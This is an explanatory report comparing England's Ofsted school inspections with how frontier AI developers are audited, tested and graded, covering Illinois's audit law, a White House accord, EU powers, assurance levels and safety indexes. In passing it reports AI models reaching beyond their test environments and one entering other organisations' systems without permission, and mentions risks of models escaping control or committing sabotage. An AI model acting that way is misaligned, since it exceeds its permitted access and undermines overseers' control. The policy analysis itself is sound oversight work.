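Tes' *Ofsted confirms no major framework changes despite criticism* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ofsted ruled out major changes to its criteria and denied that schools with results below the national average would automatically get "needs attention" for achievement. The updates that took effect in September were mostly modest. Ofsted's *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates* (2026) describes the most important one, a statistical model that groups schools in similar circumstances so that inspectors can compare their results. Ofsted also gave inspectors new guidance on which leaders can join them on learning walks, because heads of the smallest schools had felt obliged to go on all of them.

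This did not satisfy the unions. "We need urgent relief," one union leader said that month (quoted in Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Lucy Powell planning changes at Ofsted 'within months'*). The education secretary largely agreed. She called the regime "high stakes and low trust" (Tes, 2026, *Powell*) and told MPs in November that the consequences of inspection needed to change.

On 8 December she announced the reforms to inspection dates and to the "secure fit" rule. The National Governance Association adds that Ofsted will clarify when a school can postpone an inspection, such as when the head is unexpectedly absent. The report cards remain, and Oliver defended them the same day in *Report cards are right* (2026).

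The end of "secure fit" will make it harder to learn from the first year's results. It gives inspectors more freedom, which should weaken a school's incentive to hide a single problem but may make its grade depend more on which inspectors it gets. Ofsted holds weekly national panels to keep judgements consistent, but it would need something like the paired inspections of 2017 to find out whether the panels work.

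### Has gaming fallen?

It is too early to say whether the new report cards have changed how schools pursue good grades. The official statistics record grades, not how schools obtained them, and nobody has yet repeated the earlier survey questions about curriculum narrowing and misrepresentation. By March 2026 Ofsted had not carried out any of the new monitoring visits, so there was no evidence on whether schools with poor report cards improve.

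Under the multitask model, grading more areas could reduce narrowing, since a head who neglects behaviour or inclusion now risks a visible bad grade. It would not help with anything that remains ungraded, and each extra area gives staff more to prepare. At least some schools are still preparing much as they did before. One head in the June survey had written a 10,000-word self-assessment "as we wanted to cover everything", and Greenhouse's website alerts have continued.

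### One grade, several or none

Wales has gone further than England. Its inspectorate, Estyn, stopped grading schools in 2022 and now publishes written reports on their strengths and weaknesses, with recommendations and a short summary for parents. Estyn can still trigger action at a failing school by placing it in special measures. It is hard to tell how dropping grades affected pupils, because schools were recovering from the pandemic and began to introduce a new curriculum in the same year.

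An earlier Welsh reform is a reason for caution. Wales stopped publishing league tables of exam results in 2001, and the economists Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth found that its schools, except for the best quarter, then became less effective compared with those in England. This suggests that weaker schools may try less hard when the public can't easily compare them, although the study looked at league tables rather than inspection grades.

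Anyone who publishes grades, including those who rate AI developers, has to choose between one overall grade and several. One grade reaches the most people, but the result then depends heavily on where the grade boundaries fall. Several grades can show where an organisation is weak if the assessors judge each area separately. England's experience suggests that separate judgements are difficult to make, and that headteachers remain under pressure if one bad grade among several still has severe consequences.

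A written report without a grade can explain a problem properly and leaves no grade boundary to dispute. But it takes longer to read, and an organisation with good lawyers may get the wording softened. Written reports would suit AI developers better than schools in one respect. England has almost 22,000 state schools, far too many to compare by reading reports, but a regulator or journalist could read a full report on every frontier AI developer. Most of the public would not, and newspapers would probably produce their own rankings.

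## Who audits AI developers now, and what may the auditors see?

As of December 2026, no public body regularly inspects and grades AI developers as Ofsted does schools. Outsiders who want non-public information mostly depend on a private contract with the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can heavily influence when these contracted assessments happen, what they cover and what the assessors publish.

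Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to hire auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will do so sooner. The European Commission can now demand access to models. These arrangements leave developers with very different amounts of control over the process.

### Illinois will require annual audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that passes the threshold later has 90 days to comply.

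The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Commentators disagree about what the auditor has to check under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes a check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Under the Act's text, the auditor tests compliance with one section, section 10, which obliges the developer to publish a safety framework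 and comply with it. The auditor must therefore check both the legal duties in that section and the promises the company has made in its framework.

The other duties in section 10 include publishing a report with each new model, sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

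The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the safety framework is good enough. The Act lists the topics the framework must address, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but lets the company choose how strict to be, as if each school wrote its own inspection framework. The NYU center notes that several developers' safety frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer could improve its audit result by promising less. Publication limits this a little, because critics can read the safety framework and the company must justify any material change within 30 days.

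The center still defends the narrow test, because experts disagree about how to measure safety. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without settling which tests are best. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

### Who would do the Illinois audits, and on what terms?

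The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Act does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Different rules on payment and appointment might reduce this problem.

Illinois will not license auditors either. The Act only requires "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, citing the shortage of auditors and agreed standards, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The NYU center replies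 that the industry has until 2028 to prepare and that the law will create demand for auditors.

Auditors will have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can make them read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not explicitly entitle auditors to interview staff or run their own tests on a model, although it would be hard to assess a company's internal controls from documents alone.

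Employees may also be less willing to talk to these auditors than teachers are to Ofsted. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to the auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies, but an employee would have to work out whether it covers talking to a private firm that their employer has hired.

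Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law might not see the auditor's full findings. At Ofsted, by contrast, the inspectorate holds all the evidence and the school sees the draft report.

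A bad report brings no automatic penalty. However, a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework breaks the law, and the report could give the attorney general a reason to sue. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be a far smaller share.

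California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed included an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations in which, according to the NYU center, the industry had heavy influence. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own audit, but only if that document requires independent audits that are about as demanding. A voluntary promise would probably not be enough.

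### Six companies have promised the White House an audit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Models from three of these companies had recently reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic's had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

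Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection in the two-page text:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

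The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have a committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

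An auditor hired in December may therefore start work before the company has a minimum standard to be audited against. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is a weaker test than whether the systems are safe, because the designers may have aimed for too little safety. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow the differences between companies, but the industry would still be writing its own rules.

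Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments that do have deadlines do not include publishing the findings or specify what the auditors may see. There are no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord's main advantage is speed, since the auditors are due to be in place a year before the Illinois requirement begins. A company that wants a serious audit can have one under the accord, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

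### The US government tests models under unpublished rules

The federal government also tests some models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up the process. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the standard and decides which models reach it. The government can then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers share them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

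Officials finalised the detailed evaluation framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations had written to Trump asking him to release it. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the public to see the standards and procedures. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

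Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the participating companies would know the framework's details, and that several reviewed a draft at a meeting in Washington. The secrecy therefore mainly affects the public, unless the classified test questions are also hidden from the companies. If they are, secrecy could make the test harder to game than an inspection against a public standard.

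The Federation of American Scientists article also criticises the security agency for both writing the standard and applying it, because nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes in either. Ofsted similarly writes the inspection toolkit and awards the grades, but outside researchers can check its published grades, which they cannot do with results based on a classified standard.

The order says that participation is voluntary and that the process is not a licence, but a developer might reasonably conclude from events just after the order that refusing a test would be unwise. Forlini writes that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again.

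### The British and European systems

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models, sometimes before their release. The government funds it, and its staff design their own tests. It has no equivalent of Ofsted's right of entry, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. It publishes some findings but no grades. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the unpublished US rules would stop American developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

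Testing is hard to arrange because the company wants to protect its model and the testers want to protect their questions, which the developer could train future models to answer. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the institute used "secure enclaves", protected areas of a computer chip that can run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a full-sized model.

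The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the requirement that developers of the most capable ones assess and reduce serious risks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

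The European rules also cover more than the California and New York laws. Brundage and colleagues compared laws and codes across four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judged that the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, fully covers the first three and partly covers the fourth. The two state laws fully cover only information security.

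Of these bodies, the Commission has the legal powers closest to Ofsted's, but it does not have to inspect every developer on a fixed cycle. It can step in when a company's documents leave doubts about compliance, or when it suspects a serious risk. Ofsted would work in a similar way if it visited only schools that had given it cause for concern. The Commission's approach saves effort, but it could miss problems at a company whose paperwork is in order.

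### How much must the auditor take on trust?

Two companies could both announce passing an independent audit, even if one auditor spent three weeks testing a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose distinguishing such audits with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, since a very thorough audit could find that its safeguards are terrible.

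| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, used from the outside, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match what it does |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the models' inner workings, detailed records, and staff from across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
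| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the computer hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced visits | That the hardware supply chain and encryption tools are sound, and that nobody has found an unknown way to cheat |

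On this scale, an Ofsted inspection would fall between the first two levels. Inspectors gather much of their own evidence, but they have only two days, so they have to assume that the lessons and pupils they see are typical.

As of January 2026, the best AI assessments had reached only AAL-1. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did one of the first assessments at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps in a company's documents, but would probably miss a model that the company had not mentioned.

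Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Their main reason for going further is that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well but leave the underlying model easy to steal from its internal computers. A thief could then run the model without the chatbot's safeguards. Auditors can also drift towards whatever is easiest to examine, much as inspection leads schools to narrow their focus.

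The Illinois law requires only one audit a year, but an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to other software without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-3, auditors would need to know that the company had not secretly trained a large model. That requires automatic monitoring that detects changes in models, and a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, backed by cryptographic records it could not easily fake. It also requires several accredited auditors working for years, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors.

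At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company may be trying to cheat. They would have to check the chips for tampering and keep logs that nobody could alter without being detected. They would probably need government help to get national security information. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and think AAL-4 might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China. They suggest that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments begin soon, but call both dates uncertain.

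The cost estimates are also very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top levels. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, though they are frank about how little today's audits can establish.

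The Illinois law does not set an assurance level. The access it gives auditors could be enough for an AAL-2 audit if the auditor compared company records with what staff did, but a cautious developer and a low-cost auditor might agree on a less demanding one. The White House accord leaves even auditors' access to be negotiated.

### The arrangements side by side

None of these arrangements gives developers a public grade like Ofsted's. Non-profit groups do grade developers, mostly from public information. The table compares Ofsted with the official arrangements and the accord.

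| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Standard | Access | What the public sees | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofsted | Ofsted | Ofsted | Published inspection framework | Legal right to enter, see records and question staff and pupils | Report card with grades | Return visits and possibly new management |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | All "reasonably necessary" materials, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
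| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer's own controls | Not specified | No promise to publish | No penalty |
| US pre-release testing | Government | Government | Classified | Model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Very little | No formal penalty, but the government has used export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Government | The institute's own tests | Whatever the developer agrees to | Some findings | No formal penalty |
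| European Commission | Commission | Commission | EU AI Act | Documents, models and source code on demand | No routine report | Fines, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |

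## What do public safety grades of AI developers measure, and have they changed conduct?

Non-profit groups and university researchers publish grades and scores for AI developers, but they have no right to enter a company or see its records, so they work mainly from what each company chooses to disclose. The rating most like a school report card comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades in six areas and a single overall grade, which England has dropped for state schools.

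### How the AI Safety Index is made

The institute updates its index twice a year. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (six indicators), including tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release
- current harms (nine), including models' scores on four sets of safety tests and the company's response to serious incidents
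- safety frameworks (four)
- existential safety (four), meaning plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (four), mostly about whistleblowers
- information sharing (ten)

Most of the evidence came from public sources such as company documents, research papers, test scores and news reports. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom publish, including their rules for whistleblowers, and five companies answered.

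Seven outside experts, most of them academics, each gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. They used fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against each other. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to internal tests. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. A strong domain can therefore make up for a weak one, which Ofsted's rule against averaging was meant to prevent. Anthropic's overall grade, for example, combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety.

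Each letter stands for a number on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, D+ is 1.3, D is 1.0 and D- is 0.7. The "nearest grade" column below is recalculated and gives the letter closest to each company's score.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | Yes |
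| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded | No |

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable, though a company could oppose that ban and still run an excellent safety programme.

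Other indicators come closer to measuring conduct. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed on risk assessment, where they had published almost nothing, but got a C- for current harms, only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How a company's models behave in tests is therefore partly separate from how much it publishes about its own testing, and a single overall grade doesn't show the difference.

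The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's grades, which it acknowledges, is that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are true. The grades also leave out how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish enough to judge this. An auditor with access to companies' private information could check both.

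Honest answers can also bring criticism. Only OpenAI explained when outside testing of a new model took place relative to its own staff's use of it. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use first. Companies that gave no answer avoided this criticism, although reviewers still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

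### A grade decided by 0.02 points

Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute describes its numbers as grade boundaries and seems to always round down. Its domain grades fit the same rule, because the average of a company's six domain letters is always 0.06 to 0.31 points below its published score. But the institute's text is inconsistent with its tables, which show OpenAI falling from C+ to C, while the written results call OpenAI's 2.28 a C+.

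Rounding down is a reasonable rule, since a student who needs 50 marks to pass normally fails with 49. But here it affects much of what readers are likely to remember. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have had a higher grade. At least one would have scored above a C+, which none did, and one would have failed instead of three.

The small size of these gaps would matter less if the scores were very precise. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how far the reviewers disagreed, but its summary shows that they sometimes did. On governance at the weaker companies, for example, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

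Suppose, for illustration, that four reviewers graded each domain, giving each company 24 grades, and that each grade typically differed by half a point from a very large panel's grade. If those differences were independent, the typical chance error in the overall score would be 0.5 ÷ √24, or about 0.10 points. That is more than twice Anthropic's gap and five times OpenAI's. The error would be larger if some reviewers were strict in every domain. Moderate disagreement among reviewers would therefore be enough for chance to determine both companies' letter grades.

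The ranking of the companies is more reliable than their letter grades. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and a strict reviewer who graded both would have lowered both scores. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, at 0.01 points apart.

The grades are also more recent than many of the Ofsted grades English parents had to rely on. The institute published the index about a month after it stopped collecting evidence, and it plans a new edition every six months.

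### How to score a promise

Another way to rate developers is to study only their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds and reduces risks, how it decides which are acceptable, and who makes and checks the decisions.

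Under the standard, a company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. It should then use that limit to choose a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once a model shows that sign. If the company can't provide that protection, it should pause development or release until it can.

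None of the twelve documents came close to this standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural, because they judged a young field by the standards of industries with decades of practice.

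They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. It would score 75% for governance, where companies can copy arrangements from other industries, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk.

A company could also game the score, reaching 51% just by writing down commitments that its competitors have already published. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they say that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company that copied the best commitments and ignored them would get the same score as one that followed them, while a careful company that wrote little down would score badly.

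The detailed criteria do catch a cruder form of gaming. In early 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, wrote that a "maximally lazy" safety framework would set vague or extremely high danger thresholds, leave the tests unspecified, and promise to make models safe without saying how. He thought the new documents from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon were basically like that. A scorer who has to find a specific commitment for each of 65 criteria will give such a document few points, but it is harder to catch a company that makes specific commitments and doesn't keep them.

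Meta's treatment of whistleblowers shows that a company's practice can differ from its policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but they lowered its grade because the company was suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They could take this into account because it had become public. Ratings based on public evidence depend on journalists and former employees to reveal such conduct, much as Ofsted depended on whistleblowers at Holland Park.

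Scoring the documents could still be useful alongside an audit. If a developer weakened its safety framework to make the Illinois audit easier to pass, it would lose points from scorers such as SaferAI. If it made grand promises to raise its score, its auditor would have more to check. Each method would make the other harder to game, provided companies cared about both results.

The two ratings of safety frameworks are not fully independent, however. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators and some of its evidence for that domain from SaferAI, although its own reviewers assign the grades. If both organisations have overlooked the same problem, their agreement will make the verdict look more certain than it is.

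### Three editions of a transparency score

A rating might push companies to improve even if it is an imperfect measure. The longest series of scores that could show this comes from a team centred on Stanford University. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was designed to encourage developers to share more information about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. The scores measure how open a company is, so a company can score highly even if its models are unsafe.

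| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | All 14 companies filed reports | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports, and researchers compiled the other six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that all eight developers assessed in both the first and second editions had improved, by an average of 19 points, which looks like a success. The indicators were the same, so easier questions can't explain the rise. But companies now filled in a report on every indicator, which they had not done for the first edition. On average, each company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been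 public before.

The companies became more open, and the request for reports probably caused much of that change. The increase in openness is much weaker evidence that they changed how they built or tested their models. Some of the new information described existing practice, as when several companies stated that they did not use human labour to create training data. Scores also rose unevenly, by 50 points for AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and by one point for OpenAI.

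The average score fell by 17 points in the next edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated. But that edition also replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators and deliberately made several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, but now had to list the specific abilities it had trained the model to have.

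Half as many companies filed reports in 2025 as in 2024. Mistral filed only in 2024, and its score fell by 37 points. Outside researchers may have missed information that the company would have given them, although its refusal to file also made it less open. Meta filed in both years and its score still fell by 29 points, so missing reports can't explain the whole decline.

Some of the decline certainly came from reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. It did not do so in 2025, but still had the third-highest score that year. The published averages don't separate the effect of such withdrawals from that of stricter questions.

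Unlike the AI Safety Index, this index includes a measure of agreement between scorers. In 2025, two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. By a rough calculation, that is a kappa of between 0.75 and 0.8, close to the 0.795 for Ofsted's paired inspectors. But these scorers had the easier task of judging whether a company had disclosed something, not whether its safety measures would work.

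Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into responding to its assessors. After seeing their first scores in 2025, companies sent corrections, clarifications and new disclosures that raised the average by 9.7 points. A right of reply, which schools also have, removes mistakes. But a company with staff to spare for replying could improve its score relative to a busier rival's without running any more safety tests.

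### Have the AI Safety Index grades improved?

The top grade in the AI Safety Index has risen only slightly. In the first edition, in December 2024, none of the six companies scored above a C, and every safety framework got a D+ or lower. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, was not surprised, and said in comments published by his research centre, CfAA (2024), that the companies' documents concentrated on testing finished models instead of designing them to be safe. A year later, Kulp (2025) reported that few of the grades for eight companies were above a C.

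Grades for safety frameworks have risen more. By summer 2026 Anthropic's was a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. The Future of Life Institute says that companies published fuller documents as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may have done more than the grades to bring about the improvement. Reviewers complained that the four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development, which means a framework can earn a better grade for being more complete even if one of its most important promises has become weaker.

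OpenAI's and Meta's grade changes between the last two editions could each be too small to mean anything. If the institute also rounded down in winter 2025, OpenAI's C+ meant a score of at least 2.30 but below 2.70, so its fall to 2.28 was between 0.02 and 0.42 points. On the same assumption, Meta's rise from D to D+ was between 0.02 and 0.32 points.

Scores fell further at the bottom of the ranking where, by the same reasoning, xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. But the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. It also no longer had survey answers from xAI, which had supplied them for previous editions. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of children. That judgement concerns real harm, but the new indicator on incidents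 may have made the same conduct count for more than before.

Meta has the better claim to a real improvement, even if its score changed little, because it changed its conduct as well as its documents. It has run more internal and external tests, and it now rewards outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The index doesn't show that Meta made these changes because of its earlier D.

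### Do companies respond to being rated?

It is hard to show why a company changed its behaviour, because companies seldom give their reasons and usually have several. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about their own index and draw on two older examples from the technology industry.

The more convincing example concerns face recognition. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. The first three companies had reduced the differences considerably. The differences in Amazon's and Kairos's systems were about as large as those found in the first three in 2017.

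The newcomers help to show what companies did without public testing. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, the newcomers should have improved too. With only five companies, other differences between them could explain the result, and the first three may have tuned their systems to the kind of photographs the researchers used. But the researchers tested the products, so a company could not get a better result by publishing a better policy.

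The other example is Ranking Digital Rights, which in 2018 ranked 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, among others. She concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Interviews can show how people inside a company used a ranking, but some of those people had reasons to overstate or play down its effect.

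For AI developers, the best evidence is about disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about this protection. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and some did so because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. Describing a protection also doesn't prove that it works.

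The largest companies seem to feel only moderate pressure from the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may demand information about a model before they build a product on it, in which case the high scores are due more to customer demand than to the index.

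A rating can also change companies' conduct by shaping legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act, which bind even companies that ignore the index. This may be the index's most lasting effect, but it depends on legislators agreeing with the researchers about what companies should disclose.

AI Lab Watch is a more discouraging case. Stein-Perlman ran the site alone and without funding, scoring companies on the actions he thought would make AI safer. When he launched a rebuilt version in 2025, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He still thought the numbers were much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he had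 stopped maintaining the site.

Stein-Perlman wrote that the main obstacle to safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic was getting leaders to agree to moderately costly measures, more than a shortage of good plans from the safety team. A low grade could help that team argue its case. But unlike a failed Ofsted inspection, an F in the AI Safety Index brings no return visits or change of management. A chief executive who can tolerate the bad publicity can therefore ignore it.

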